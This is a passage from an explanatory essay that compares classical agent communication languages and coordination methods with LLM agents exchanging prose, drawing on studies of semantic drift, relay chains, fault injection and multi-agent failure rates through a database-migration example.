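The migration agent owes nothing yet, because the condition hasn't been met. On Thursday afternoon the backup agent reports a successful check, and the commitment becomes unconditional. On Friday at 16:30 the migration agent finishes moving the table, which discharges the commitment. If the table had still been in the old database after 18:00, the migration agent would have violated the commitment, whatever its intentions were. A set of agents can also have rules for cancelling commitments, such as letting a debtor withdraw with a day's notice.

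FIPA's `agree`, by contrast, is formally an `inform` about the sender's intention to do the work once the condition holds. An agent that agrees on Monday to move the table, sincerely intending to do it, and drops the plan on Tuesday has broken no rule about `agree`.

The same approach works for statements. An agent that sends an `inform` can become committed to the truth of what it sent, so the backup agent would be responsible for its mistake even if it believed what it sent. *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2013) treats the formal meaning of messages as a basis for checking compliance, and commitments seem much better suited to that than beliefs. An observer still needs a way to check whether the table has moved without relying on the migration agent's own report, and the parties have to agree on what counts as a verified backup.

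### Protocols as flows of information

Commitments don't determine which messages an agent may send at a given point. Developers often specify this as a sequence of steps, but in *Social Computing and Decentralized AI* (2025), a set of lecture slides, Singh argues that control flow of this kind is impossible between autonomous parties, because neither controls the other. His alternative is BSPL, the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language, which he introduced in *Information-Driven Interaction-Oriented Programming* (2011). A BSPL protocol states what information each message needs and what information it adds. In simplified notation, the handoff could be:

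```
planner  -> migrator:  offer   [out id, out task, out deadline]
migrator -> planner:   accept  [in id, in task, in deadline, out answer, out start]
migrator -> planner:   decline [in id, in task, in deadline, out answer]
migrator -> planner:   report  [in id, in start, out result]
```

The sender must already know any item marked `in`, from the current exchange or from elsewhere, and supplies any item marked `out` for the first time in that message. The `id` is the key, which identifies one run of the protocol, and each item can have only one value within a run.

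The order of messages follows from these rules. The migration agent can't accept before it receives the offer, because it doesn't yet have the `id`, `task` or `deadline`. It can't both accept and decline, because each would supply a value for `answer`. It can't report after declining, because only `accept` supplies `start`. Each agent can apply the rules using only the messages it has sent and received, so the agents need no shared store or coordinator. If the network delivers the report before the acceptance, the protocol still works, because it has no rule about the order of arrival.

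BSPL doesn't define what accepting something means, but a designer can attach a commitment to the same items, such as a commitment to produce `result` by `deadline`. Research on such protocols continues. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2025) presents software for building agents that use them.

### Why so few people used these languages

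The best evidence from the time comes from Labrou and colleagues, whose list of KQML's failures is fairly credible because Labrou and Finin had worked on the language themselves. By 1999 KQML was the only agent communication language that people other than its developers had used substantially. But different implementations generally couldn't exchange messages, which was what the language was for. KQML had no official specification, so groups made their own dialects. Labrou and colleagues mainly blame a lack of motivation, since a research group gained nothing from making its agents compatible with another group's.

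FIPA had the authority that KQML lacked, but as of spring 1998 no developer of a published, deployed system claimed to use FIPA's language. That was early, and developers later built FIPA-compliant platforms such as JADE, which Bădică and colleagues name among the long-standing systems of classical agent research.

Labrou and colleagues also describe how much work both languages left to their adopters. An agent needs a way to register its name and find other agents that can help it. No standard service did this, so every project built its own. Labrou and colleagues thought programmers would find this more disappointing than the unsolved problems with semantics, and regretted that researchers had put so much effort into those problems.

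Many of the logics behind the formal definitions, however, were impossible to compute or had no efficient implementation, so programmers coded each performative according to their own intuitive understanding of it. Two agents could both nominally support `inform` and still treat it differently. The definitions should have prevented this, but they couldn't if nobody implemented them or could test whether agents followed them.

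A more speculative explanation is that ontologies were hard to agree on. Two companies that want their agents to exchange the message about Priya's migration must first agree on the meaning of `no-write` and every other term. Labrou and colleagues said in 1999 that basic ontologies still needed attention, but didn't present this as the main reason for slow adoption. Bădică and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in expert systems, where people had to collect rules from specialists by hand and could never collect enough. Agent languages plausibly ran into the same limit, though this is an argument from analogy.

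The explanation based on simpler web interfaces also goes beyond the evidence from the 1990s. Labrou and colleagues observed that agent languages had developed separately from mainstream internet technology and that no major company had shown interest. They suggested replacing the Lisp-like syntax with XML, a general notation for structured data. But they wrote before the simpler interfaces became common. A company offering such an interface publishes a short list of operations and explains them in ordinary prose, and a programmer reads the explanation once and writes code to match. The programmer's understanding replaces the ontology, and no theory of belief is needed. This was probably enough for most purposes, because most programs only needed to call a known service, not negotiate with an unfamiliar program.

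Yan and colleagues' complaint that these languages had small vocabularies is less convincing, because KQML let any community add performatives and FIPA let developers add their own fields. These additions made the languages more expressive, but only for programs that supported them.

Incompatibility remained a problem after the classical languages fell out of use. *Coral Protocol* (Georgio, Forder and colleagues, 2025) describes the current protocols for connecting AI agents as a patchwork of incompatible approaches, though it promotes another protocol as the remedy.

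## Which classical assumptions fail when agents write in natural language?

LLM agents that write prose skip the prior agreement on vocabulary and format that classical systems needed. But that agreement let classical designers assume that a program would recognise the entry it was waiting for, and that a word meant the same to sender and receiver.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov argue that LLM agents break three of these assumptions because their output varies, their messages have no types, and the meaning of what they pass on can shift gradually. Their prediction-market experiment didn't test this argument, but the handoff about Priya's database shows fairly clearly how these three problems and three others arise.

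### Exact triggers

In Linda, the migration agent could wait for the tuple `("backup", "company-db", "verified")`. It would wake up when that tuple appeared and at no other time. Now suppose the backup agent posts its reports in prose. It might write any of these:

- The backup is verified.
- Checksums match on all 212 files.
- The backup has not been verified yet.
- Backup verified, except for billing.

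A search for "verified" finds the first, third and fourth reports, but only the first clearly lifts the ban on billing. The search misses the second, which might also be enough to lift the ban. A programmer could add rules for "not" and "except", but the agent may phrase its next report differently. A language model's judgement therefore replaces the exact test, and that judgement will sometimes be wrong.

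Because the messages have no types, the system can only check an agent's output afterwards and, if it is malformed, ask for another attempt.

Agents also may not use the store at all. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes agents that had a store for their own convenience and didn't know that any other agent existed. When a listing showed them another agent's entry, they almost always read it (213 of 215 cases in one implementation and 280 of 286 in the other). They were less reliable about writing. Without a generic workflow instruction, three quarters of the agents running GPT-6 Astra never posted their own intermediate result after finding the store empty at the start. GPT-5.4 mini kept writing without the instruction, but was less likely to look at the store a second time. By contrast, Hearsay-II's monitor queued a module every time a matching change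 appeared on the board.

### The same input, a different message

An LLM agent's output is a sample from a probability distribution. Given the same instructions twice, the planner might write one handoff that includes the ban on billing and another that leaves it out. A model's temperature setting controls how random its choices are, and many models still vary when developers set it to zero, as La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*.

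When a message appears to be lost, classical software sends it again, which is safe if the receiver can recognise the second copy as a duplicate. If the software instead asks the planner to write the handoff again, the migration agent may receive two versions with different restrictions. Storing the original text and resending it prevents this.

Testing is harder to fix. If the migration agent respects the ban in 98 percent of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that it does so in all of twenty migrations is 0.98^20, or about 67 percent. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov conclude that developers must read a classical specification as describing what happens on average. Average behavior may be acceptable for the quality of a report, but Priya needs the ban to hold every time, which is a reason to enforce it in ordinary software.

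Process algebras are formal languages for describing programs that run side by side. One of them, CSP, can describe a process that chooses unpredictably between several next steps, so Nechepurenko and Shuvalov overstate their case when they write that most process algebras, including this one, assume deterministic behaviour. But the designer has to specify those steps, and nobody can list every handoff that a language model might write.

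### Wrong by degrees

Suppose the planner's instruction passes through two other agents before the migration agent writes it down:

| Agent | What it writes |
|---|---|
| Planner | Do not touch the billing table until the backup is verified. |
| Coordinator | Leave billing alone until the backup has been checked. |
| Scheduler | Move billing last, once the backup is done. |
| Migration agent | Billing: last, after backup. |

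The original ban now only describes the order of work. A backup can be finished but empty, so the last version allows what the first was meant to prevent. Yet each agent paraphrased the line above it more or less fairly. This is semantic drift, and experiments have since measured how much information agents lose this way.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov contrast this with classical coordination, where sending the wrong message is a failure that either happened or didn't. Classical entries could also be partly right, which is why Hearsay-II rated its guesses from 0 to 100, but the contrast is clearest for copying. When a program passes on `"until": "backup_verified"`, another program can check whether the copy matches the original exactly. A program that compares two paraphrases needs a rule for how much difference is too much, and it could approve every step in the table but still miss the change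 from the first line to the last.

### One meaning per term

Agents can also misunderstand each other when the wording arrives intact. Suppose the backup agent uses "verified" to mean that the checksums match, so the copy is identical to the original file, but the migration agent takes it to mean that somebody has restored the backup and found the data in it. If the backup program exported an empty file and copied it perfectly, the backup agent will truthfully report that the backup is verified, and the migration agent will start changing the billing table.

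In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026) give the example of a policy agent that tells another agent to "flag high-risk cases". If one agent takes "high-risk" to cover any concern and the other takes it to cover only severe cases, the system fails silently, because both appear to be enforcing the same policy. This can happen even when both agents use the same model, since their instructions, later training or updates may differ.

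Agents can also appear to agree while having different preferences. *Quantifying Divergence in Inter-LLM Communication Through API Retrieval and Ranking* (2026) compares how models choose among APIs, the interfaces programs use to access other services. Models can retrieve the same APIs but rank them differently. Two agents might therefore agree on a list of three backup tools, then each use a different one.

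Groups of agents also invent terms. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, describes the Emergence World experiment, which followed eight small populations of agents over days and weeks. In one population, agents started calling independent reviewers "cold hands" and soon used the phrase without explaining it. Nobody had asked them to invent expressions or rewarded them for doing so. A shared term can help the agents that know it, but an agent that joins later has no ontology in which to look it up.

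### Facts and discussion

FIPA-ACL uses different performatives for proposals and reports of fact, but in natural-language messages between LLM agents, proposals, guesses and results can all look alike. Suppose the planner writes in the morning, "Say the backup is verified by noon, then billing can move at one." An agent that reads this in the afternoon, or reads another agent's summary of it, may conclude that the backup was verified at noon. Zhou and colleagues describe how such a mistake spreads when the agent reports its misreading as the state of the task in its next message, and another agent that can't observe the database plans around it.

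The purpose of a sentence can also be unclear. La Malfa and colleagues use the example "a car is coming", which might be information, a warning or an order. (Their labels for the kinds of speech act differ from Austin's.) "The backup is still running" could likewise be a status report or a request to wait.

Promises have the same weakness. Bădică and colleagues imagine an agent that announces it will summarise the meeting notes so that the others leave the job alone, and they add that this is flexible but comes with no guarantee. In Linda, only one program could remove the tuple for a task, which guaranteed that two programs would not both take it. If two LLM agents announce at the same moment that they will move the customer table, the announcements don't prevent both from starting.

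### The cost of reading

Hearsay-II checked what kind of change had occurred before it ran a module's more compute-intensive test. When entries are written in prose, an agent generally has to read an entry with a language model to find out whether it matters.

Suppose ten agents share a board where each entry is 150 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and every agent rereads the whole board whenever a new entry appears. By the 200th entry the board holds 30,000 tokens, but the agents have read about 30 million between them. The amount read grows roughly with the square of the number of entries. Developers can reduce it with summaries or a search function, but a summary may leave out the ban on billing, and a search function has to identify relevant entries, which is the trigger problem again.

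The increase was smaller in Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's experiment. A pipeline of three agents used about 3.6 times as many tokens per question as three independent agents, because each stage had to read material from earlier stages. A planner with specialists used about 3.2 times as many. La Malfa and colleagues cite two methods for cutting unnecessary messages. One saved between 28 and 73 percent of tokens and the other around 20 percent, but both require a new optimisation for each kind of task.

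### Does text lose too much of what a model represents?

Zhou and colleagues make a more fundamental objection to prose. A language model represents its current situation internally as a long list of numbers, and a sentence can't preserve all of them. Different internal states can therefore produce the same sentence, which makes text a many-to-one projection. In slightly simplified notation:

```
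message:           l = f(h_A)
reconstruction:    ĥ = f⁻¹(l)
error at step t:   δ_t = ‖h_t − ĥ_t‖
total error:       L = Σ_t E[δ_t²]
```

`h_A` is the sender's internal state, and `f` turns it into text. The receiver uses `f⁻¹`, an approximate inverse, to reconstruct that state as `ĥ`. The error is the distance between `h_A` and `ĥ`, and the last line squares it, averages it over agents (`E`) and sums it over all steps. Zhou and colleagues argue that the total can't reach zero and that the errors accumulate until the agents' behaviour diverges. They want future models to exchange internal states directly, an approach called latent communication.

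Two planners that interpret "do not touch" differently could indeed write the same sentence, but coordination doesn't require the receiver to recover everything in the sender's state. The migration agent needs the task, the deadline and the restriction. If it gets those right, it doesn't matter that the sentence left out the planner's thoughts about three other schedules. The planner and the migration agent have different jobs, so their internal states ought to differ. If they run on different models, the distance in the formula is undefined until somebody finds a way to translate one model's numbers into the other's.

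The argument would also count against structured messages and classical blackboards. The JSON record of the handoff is also a many-to-one projection, and it leaves out far more than a paragraph would. Hearsay-II's modules coordinated even though they kept most of their internal working off the blackboard. Losing information does harm when two states that call for different actions lead to the same message. "Do not touch" is such a case, but an extra sentence would fix it.

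The claim about accumulation is weaker still. The formula adds a positive error at each step, so the total grows however the agents behave. Ten messages with a squared error of 0.01 each give a total of 0.1, even if the tenth agent is no more mistaken than the first. Errors compound only if one error makes the next larger and agents don't correct errors along the way, for example by checking the database. Zhou and colleagues assert this but offer no measurements. Drift through repeated paraphrase is a risk, but the formula isn't evidence of it.

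Schoenegger and colleagues avoid the problem of internal states by testing only whether agents respond alike. Two agents judge whether a term applies to each of a series of cases, and a public ledger stores their answers. The term enters a shared vocabulary only if the upper confidence limit on their rate of contradiction is low enough. In the simulations, the threshold was 5 percent at 95 percent confidence. By their formula, the term "verified" would need at least 52 cases on which both agents gave a definite answer, even if they never contradicted each other.

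In simulations with six colour words, when agents differed moderately in how they used some of the words, restricting them to approved words cut contradictions from 7.4 to 2.1 percent but left them with 2.6 words on average. When the agents used words at random, the test correctly approved none in 95 of 100 runs. In a content-moderation task with fine-tuned language models, the method reduced disagreement by 51 percent. The method assumes that agents' answers in the test match their later behaviour. It also tests terms one at a time, so it could approve both "billing" and "verified" without detecting that the agents disagree about "until".

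### Should agents return to formal languages?

La Malfa and colleagues think LLM developers are rediscovering problems that agent researchers dealt with decades ago. In their view, many multi-agent systems lack the autonomy and social interaction that the term implies. The models learn to respond to users rather than to one another, and an orchestrator or a prompt then makes them cooperate.

La Malfa and colleagues also criticise the lack of asynchronous operation, in which agents act at their own pace and messages can arrive at any time. Suppose the planner moves the deadline to Thursday while the migration agent is halfway through copying a table. An asynchronous system needs a rule for whether the new message interrupts the copying or waits. Agents that take turns don't need this rule, but they can't respond to the change in time. La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 works that used or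 discussed asynchronous agents. Their search ended in 2025, and the criticism probably applies less to newer systems such as Claude Code's agent teams, where messages can wait in a mailbox.

The paper recommends structured message formats inspired by KQML and says these can remove the ambiguities of natural language. I think that is optimistic. A performative would settle whether "a car is coming" is a warning, but KQML's own users developed incompatible dialects, and a label such as `no-write` would still need a definition. Michael Wooldridge, one of the paper's co-authors, showed in 1999 how hard it is to check that a program respects a formal language's definitions.

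Vinton Cerf, who co-designed the internet's core protocols, has a similar worry. In his Communications of the ACM column *Building Safer and Interoperable AI Systems*, he observes that people often misunderstand one another in natural language, giving the example of someone who asks for a glass of water and gets a flyswatter. He suggests that agents may need a controlled vocabulary and a way to confirm intent. He calls this a conjecture and says he is no expert on AI, but he has kept to the view. CircleID's *Vinton Cerf Retires After Two Decades at Google* reports his prediction that standard protocols will become essential for autonomous agents.

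The best argument for prose is that nobody can design a field for everything. Suppose Priya adds that the finance team is closing its accounts on Thursday afternoon, so the migration should go easy on the database then. The JSON record has no field for this. A FIPA-ACL agent could interpret it only if the ontology already had a suitable term. Otherwise, it would reply `not-understood`. An LLM agent can work out that it should pause the heaviest copying for a few hours, even if its developer never thought about accounting. Bădică and colleagues see brittleness in new situations as the main weakness of the older languages, though they were clear and predictable.

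LLM agents can also ask what a message means. The migration agent might ask whether "do not touch" covers reading, and the planner can answer even if no protocol designer foresaw the question. But the migration agent will ask only if it notices the ambiguity, and in the "high-risk" example neither agent has any reason to ask. Ambiguous requests also force agents into slow rounds of clarification that add to the computing load, according to Help Net Security's *Building the missing layers for an internet of agents*.

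Agents can catch some hidden disagreements by stating their interpretations before anyone sees a problem. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) examines pairs in which a planner and an actor understand the state of a task differently, even though the actor is following its assigned sub-goal. Stating and reconciling both interpretations improved coordination without an outside source of truth. But comparing interpretations does not catch errors that both agents share. If the planner and the migration agent both take matching checksums as proof of a good backup, the comparison will not reveal that the file is empty.

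### Which classical ideas survive?

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov argue that the structure around the messages can stay largely the same. A developer can still specify who may send messages to whom (the topology), who has the authority to make each decision, when agents act, how the system combines their outputs and when it stops. These rules treat each agent as a black box, so they don't depend on how it produces its text.

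In the running example, software could let only Priya lift the ban on billing, and could refer a question to her if the planner and the migration agent haven't settled it after three exchanges. It can enforce both rules without interpreting the conversation, as long as it can identify Priya and gives her a specific control for lifting the ban. Stopping rules may matter more than they used to. La Malfa and colleagues cite CAMEL, an early system of paired LLM agents, whose developers saw agents swap roles, repeat instructions and get stuck in endless exchanges.

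Rules that depend on the content of messages are harder to apply when agents write in natural language. Agents in the prediction-market experiment gave their answers as probabilities, so a program could average the answers or end a discussion once they were within 0.05 of one another. A program can't average three paragraphs about whether a backup is safe. To decide whether the paragraphs agree, it needs a language model to interpret them or a field where each agent must answer yes or no.

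## What goes wrong when agents pass on information in prose?

A team of agents can have every fact a decision requires and still get the decision wrong. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) sets out three requirements for avoiding this: the message must contain enough information, the sender must select the relevant facts, and the receiver must use them correctly. The agents in its experiments sent probabilities or short records such as `E017=1`, and very little free prose, so the failures it reports would remain even if developers got rid of prose. Those failures are a useful baseline for the studies in which agents wrote paragraphs.

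### Enough information

Suppose a customer has ordered one of two types of connector, and a warehouse has sent one of the two. One agent knows which type the customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. Each type is equally likely in both cases, so neither agent can tell alone whether they match:

| Ordered | Delivered | Match? | First agent's estimate | Second agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
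| A | A | Yes | 50% | 50% |
| A | B | No | 50% | 50% |
| B | A | No | 50% | 50% |
| B | B | Yes | 50% | 50% |

Both agents are honest, and each estimate is correct given what its agent knows. But the estimates are the same in all four cases, so a third agent learns nothing from them. If the two agents had sent the connector types, the third agent would have had the answer.

Chu and Shen define the reporting loss, which is the information that disappears when agents send probabilities in place of their evidence:

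```
Δ_P = R*(P*) − R*(U) = I(Y; U | S, P*)
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y | The outcome, such as match or no match |
| U | All the agents' private evidence |
| S | Information that every agent has |
| P* | The agents' probabilities, each exactly right given S and that agent's own evidence |
| R*(Z) | The lowest average penalty anyone can achieve by predicting Y from S and Z |
| I(Y; U \| S, P*) | How much U still reveals about Y to somebody who already has S and P* |

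The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the prediction gave to what happened. A prediction of 50 percent has a penalty of 0.693 either way, and a certain, correct prediction has a penalty of 0. For the connectors, `R*(P*)` is 0.693 and `R*(U)` is 0, so the reporting loss is 0.693, which is all the information there was to find out. A better model wouldn't reduce this loss, because the formula already assumes perfect estimates.

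Sometimes agents can combine what they know by sharing only probabilities. Suppose three agents have all seen an inspection that puts the odds that a machine is faulty at 3 to 1, and each also has a private sensor that is right 70 percent of the time. Two sensors indicate a fault and one doesn't, so two agents report odds of 7 to 1 and the third reports 9 to 7. Multiplying these gives 63 to 1, which is far too high because it counts the inspection three times. Dividing twice by the inspection's odds removes the extra counts and leaves 7 to 1, the same answer an agent with all the readings would reach.

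This correction works because the sensors' errors are independent. But the connector types matter only in combination, so no arithmetic on the two estimates can recover the combination. The experiments largely matched the theory. With the sensors, corrected probabilities from two Qwen models gave the exact answer for all 32 patterns of readings. In a harder version of the connector task, which added capacity and temperature, the same method got 44 of 60 cases right, while forwarding the specifications got all 60 right. In nine settings of a further task, the measured penalty for the larger Qwen model was within 0.020 of the formula's value. The smaller model fitted the formula less well because it also made mistakes of its own.

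The handoff about Priya's database could fail in the same way. Suppose the backup agent knows which tables it has copied and the planner knows which tables the migration will change. If each reports that the migration is "probably safe", Priya still doesn't know whether the two lists of tables match. A JSON field containing `0.5` would omit the same information.

### Chains in which later agents never see the question

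A much larger loss appeared in a relay, a chain of agents where each restates what it received from the one before. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) tested relays of different lengths on 200 four-option questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. All the agents ran GPT-4.1 mini and wrote prose.

| Agents in the relay | Correct answers |
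|---|---|
| 1 | 90.7% |
| 2 | 41.2% |
| 3 | 43.5% |
| 5 | 22.5% |

Random guessing would get 25 percent. Judging by the prompts, the table seems to measure something narrower than semantic drift. The first agent's instructions were to analyse what the question was asking, in two or three paragraphs, and not to answer it. Every later agent saw only the previous agent's message, so the last one had to choose a letter for a question it had never seen, perhaps without the options. Most of the loss came at the first handoff, and the relay of three did no worse than the relay of two, whereas steady drift would have lowered the score with each handoff.

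Ao and colleagues also prove a general limit. If no new evidence enters along the way, no network of agents can beat an ideal decision-maker that sees the original evidence. For a relay, with the same logarithmic penalty as above, the total loss is a sum over the handoffs:

```
total loss = Σ_k I(Y; M_(k−1) | M_k)
```

`M_k` is the message after handoff `k`. Each term is the information about the answer that a reader of the new message would gain by also seeing the previous one. Unlike the formula for differences between agents' internal states, this one counts only information that bears on the answer. A handoff that preserves all of that information adds zero, so a long relay needn't be worse than a short one. The proof holds for any kind of message, not only prose. It also compares the relay with an ideal reader, whereas a real model may miss something on its first reading, so a second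 pass over the same evidence can still help.

In another condition, the relay passed on four probabilities, one for each option, and got 75.2 percent right with three agents. The prose relay got 58.1 percent on the same 50 questions. This gap of 17 points is weak evidence against prose, because the two relays differed in content as well as format. The first agent in the probability relay had to give its view of the answer, which the first agent in the prose relay was forbidden to do. It also had the whole question, so its probabilities contained nearly everything the last agent needed. That may explain why the result looks like the opposite of Chu and Shen's.

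Ao and colleagues themselves warn about this kind of difference in information, and their other conditions show how large its effect can be. On questions about 200 invented entities, a single agent got 24.3 percent right without a lookup tool and 82.7 percent with one. If a developer had added the tool and a second agent at the same time, the 58-point gain would have appeared to come from using a team. On MMLU, where the model already knew most of the answers, access to Wikipedia didn't help (87.2 percent). A fair test gives both designs the same evidence and the same limit on how much can reach the final agent.

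In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) kept the model, stages and prompts the same and changed only whether the later stages could also see the original problem. On a set of 200 competition mathematics problems, a four-stage chain running Gemma 3 12B solved 15.0 percent when each stage saw only the previous stage's output and 55.5 percent when every stage also saw the problem. A single call to the model solved 79.5 percent. To check whether longer prompts explained the improvement, they replaced nearly all the problem's words with blanks in a test on another set of problems, and this recovered none of the lost accuracy.

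They could also separate what the sender kept from whether it wrote prose or a list. Take the problem "Ann has 3 times as many apples as Bob, who has 4. How many does Ann have?" An agent that passes on only the quantities and the question sends 3, 4 and "How many does Ann have?", and the next agent can't tell whether to add or multiply. Telling the sender to keep the relationships between the quantities avoids this. These are the percentage points that Gemma 3 12B lost in a three-stage chain:

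| What the sender kept | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

Prose did better in both rows, perhaps because it is hard to write a sentence about two numbers without saying how they are related. Across nine models, keeping the relationships saved 6.3 points on average and writing prose saved 5.2. On a second set of problems, though, prose made little difference for three of the four models tested. The lists also weren't structured messages in the strict sense, because no program checked them against a schema. Relay experiments such as *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) vary the format more directly. Still, the result counts against the idea that agents lose information mainly because they write in sentences.

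### Choosing what to send

An agent may be able to express a fact clearly without knowing that another agent needs it. In Chu and Shen's lookup task, one agent has a manual that lists 16 or 64 error codes and whether each requires a repair. Another agent knows which code the machine is showing. Together they can send at most 64 tokens to a final agent, which makes the decision.

If the agent with the manual has to write first, it can't send the whole manual, since even the short one takes 124 tokens in the format `E017=1`. A fixed rule that sent as many entries as would fit sent seven, and these included the right one in 29 of 100 cases. The final agent had to guess in the other 71, and got 74 right overall. When the other agent sent the code first, the agent with the manual could reply with one entry, and the team got all 100 right. Both methods scored 100 when every agent knew the code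 from the start, so the advantage of sending the code first came from letting the agent with the manual learn which entry to send.

The theory of communication complexity, which studies how many bits two parties must exchange to compute something, explains the size of this advantage. Sending a whole manual of 64 yes-or-no entries takes 64 bits, while asking first takes six bits to identify the code and one for the answer. But a compact format can remove the advantage. When Chu and Shen packed four entries into each hexadecimal digit, the whole manual fitted within the limit, and sending everything at once worked as well as asking.

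The one-way version did slightly worse when a language model chose which entries to send. The larger Qwen model, which had guidance to send at most five entries, got 69 right. Asking first didn't always work either. In 32 of 50 exchanges, the small model Gemma 4 E4B failed to pass on the code, usually because it sent an empty message that the software accepted as valid. It got 35 of 50 right when asking first and 37 with the fixed one-way rule. Whenever both the code and the right entry arrived, its answer was correct. The smaller Qwen model also sometimes omitted the code, and in 17 of the 18 errors that followed, the final agent gave its wrong answer with complete certainty.

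Groups that talk freely also have trouble choosing what to say. Chu and Shen cite HiddenBench, a test in which each agent has only some of the facts. Across 15 models, groups got 30.1 percent of the decisions right, while a single agent with all the facts got 80.7 percent. Psychologists had found decades earlier that people in groups spend too much time on what everybody already knows, so at least part of the problem comes from group conversation rather than from language models. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) sorts failed collaborations by theme, and several themes involve agents not asking questions they needed to ask. For example, agents moved puzzle pieces without confirming the layout, or scheduled a meeting without clarifying conflicting constraints.

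A fixed format could help here by giving the planner a field for each fact the migration agent always needs. It would help less with facts that matter only this time, such as the finance team closing its accounts on Thursday, because the planner would still have to realise that they matter.

### Using what arrives

Chu and Shen then gave the larger Qwen model a message with nothing missing. It contained a manual of 1,024 entries in hexadecimal and took about 240 tokens. With up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning, the model answered 22 of 25 cases correctly. When they reran the same prompts with up to 32,768 tokens, it answered all 25 correctly. The sample is small, but the rerun suggests that the model had trouble decoding the message within the smaller limit. An ordinary program would have found the right digit immediately. The errors came from a compact, exact format that didn't suit a language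 model, rather than from prose.

Asking first also scored 25 out of 25, with only 28 tokens of messages. But it used about 42,600 tokens of model processing per case, compared with 5,100 for sending the whole table, because several agents had to reason.

A receiver can also trust a message too much. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) examines agents that had enough evidence of their own but also received a message from an earlier agent. When the message was wrong, they abandoned up to 32 percent of the answers they would otherwise have got right. In 94 percent of the cases the researchers audited, they switched to the message's wrong answer. If the planner writes that the backup is fine, the migration agent may accept this even though it has the log showing that the backup failed.

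### A second path to the evidence

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond to faulty messages. In more than 29,000 runs, the researchers deliberately deleted, delayed, repeated or altered messages between agents working on 100 tasks, ranging from online shopping to software repair. The fault reached its target in 15,882 runs, and 80.2 percent of those failed.

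They counted a failure as silent if the work continued without any immediate rejection or stop and failed later. Of 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7 percent were silent, but the share depended heavily on the type of fault:

| Fault | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|
| Part of the content missing | 76.2% |
| Content altered | 26.3% |
| Old message delivered again | 10.0% |
| Request for work not delivered | 2.3% |
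| Evidence not delivered, or too late | 0% |

An agent waiting for a message may notice if none arrives, but an incomplete message is easier to miss. In one case, a verifier accepted a worker's report that arrived without three required evidence fields. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the task also required supporting evidence. Some of these silent failures are therefore less serious than the word "failure" suggests.

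Zhou, Zhang and colleagues present such faults as a particular danger of open-ended language, but that report had named fields, and a program with a schema could have rejected it for lacking three of them. Prose makes the problem worse because it has no required fields, so only an agent that already knows what to expect can notice a gap. A schema is less help with altered content, because it accepts a wrong date as long as the date is valid.

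The share of tasks completed depended heavily on how the agents were arranged. In the sequential workflow, a planner instructed a worker, the worker sent its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reported to an agent that made the final decision. In the hierarchical workflow, a supervisor delegated the task and received the evidence back. The flat workflow differed from the sequential one only in that the worker also sent its evidence directly to the deciding agent. With faults, the flat workflow completed 53.0 percent of its tasks, the sequential one 3.3 percent and the hierarchical one 3.2 percent.

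This doesn't mean flat teams are generally sixteen times as reliable, because the software damaged the evidence on its way to the verifier and left the direct copy intact. Five of the six fault conditions in the main experiment targeted this handoff. When the fault came earlier, before the worker had evidence to copy, the workflows differed by less than one percentage point. The advantage came from having a route to the evidence that avoided the fault. Similarly, in some administrative tasks with no second route, a lost observation did little harm if the agent later looked at the same table again. Of the 82 runs where the agent did so, 74 succeeded. All 28 runs without a second look failed.

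A smaller experiment tested how far this goes. The researchers added checks that could detect bad evidence and request it again, then corrupted more and more of the routes. Each cell gives the number of successful runs out of 18, without and with the protection:

| What the fault corrupted | Sequential | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| The first delivery of the evidence | 0 → 18 | 18 → 18 |
| The first delivery and the repeats | 0 → 0 | 18 → 18 |
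| Every route to the evidence | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Sending more copies of a corrupted report doesn't help. A migration agent that can read the backup log itself is therefore better protected than one that receives the backup agent's summary from both the planner and the coordinator.

But a second path helps only if the receiver uses it. In the flat workflow, messages with missing content still led to failure in 97.7 percent of runs on one set of tasks and in all runs on two others, even though an intact copy had arrived by the direct route. An agent probably relies on the intact copy when it receives nothing from the verifier, but has less reason to when it receives a plausible but incomplete report. Silent failures made up 51.6 percent of the failures that remained in the flat workflow, compared with 18.6 percent in the sequential one.

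These results fit those from chains without deliberate damage. Bu and colleagues showed the original problem to only one stage, and found that this worked best at the stage after the one that lost the information. For Gemma 3 12B, this recovered 23.5 of the 25 points that the chain could regain, while showing the problem to the stage before the loss made the results slightly worse. A mistake adds to the damage from missing information. In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026), later stages saw only the previous stage's output, and a single fault at the first stage left four models with between 23 and 67 percent of their fault-free accuracy.

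### How often do ordinary runs fail this way?

Researchers constructed all of these cases, so the cases don't show how common each problem is. The usual source for that is MAST, a classification of failures from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Expert annotators read 150 traces (full records of a team's run) and developed a list of 14 types of failure. Their agreement was high, at 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then applied the list to a larger collection, with 1,642 traces from seven frameworks in the latest version.

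| Category | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| System design, such as repeating steps or not knowing when to stop | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents, such as failing to ask for clarification | 32.3% |
| Checking of results | 23.5% |

Older articles often give 41.8, 36.9 and 21.3 percent, which come from an earlier version with 210 traces.

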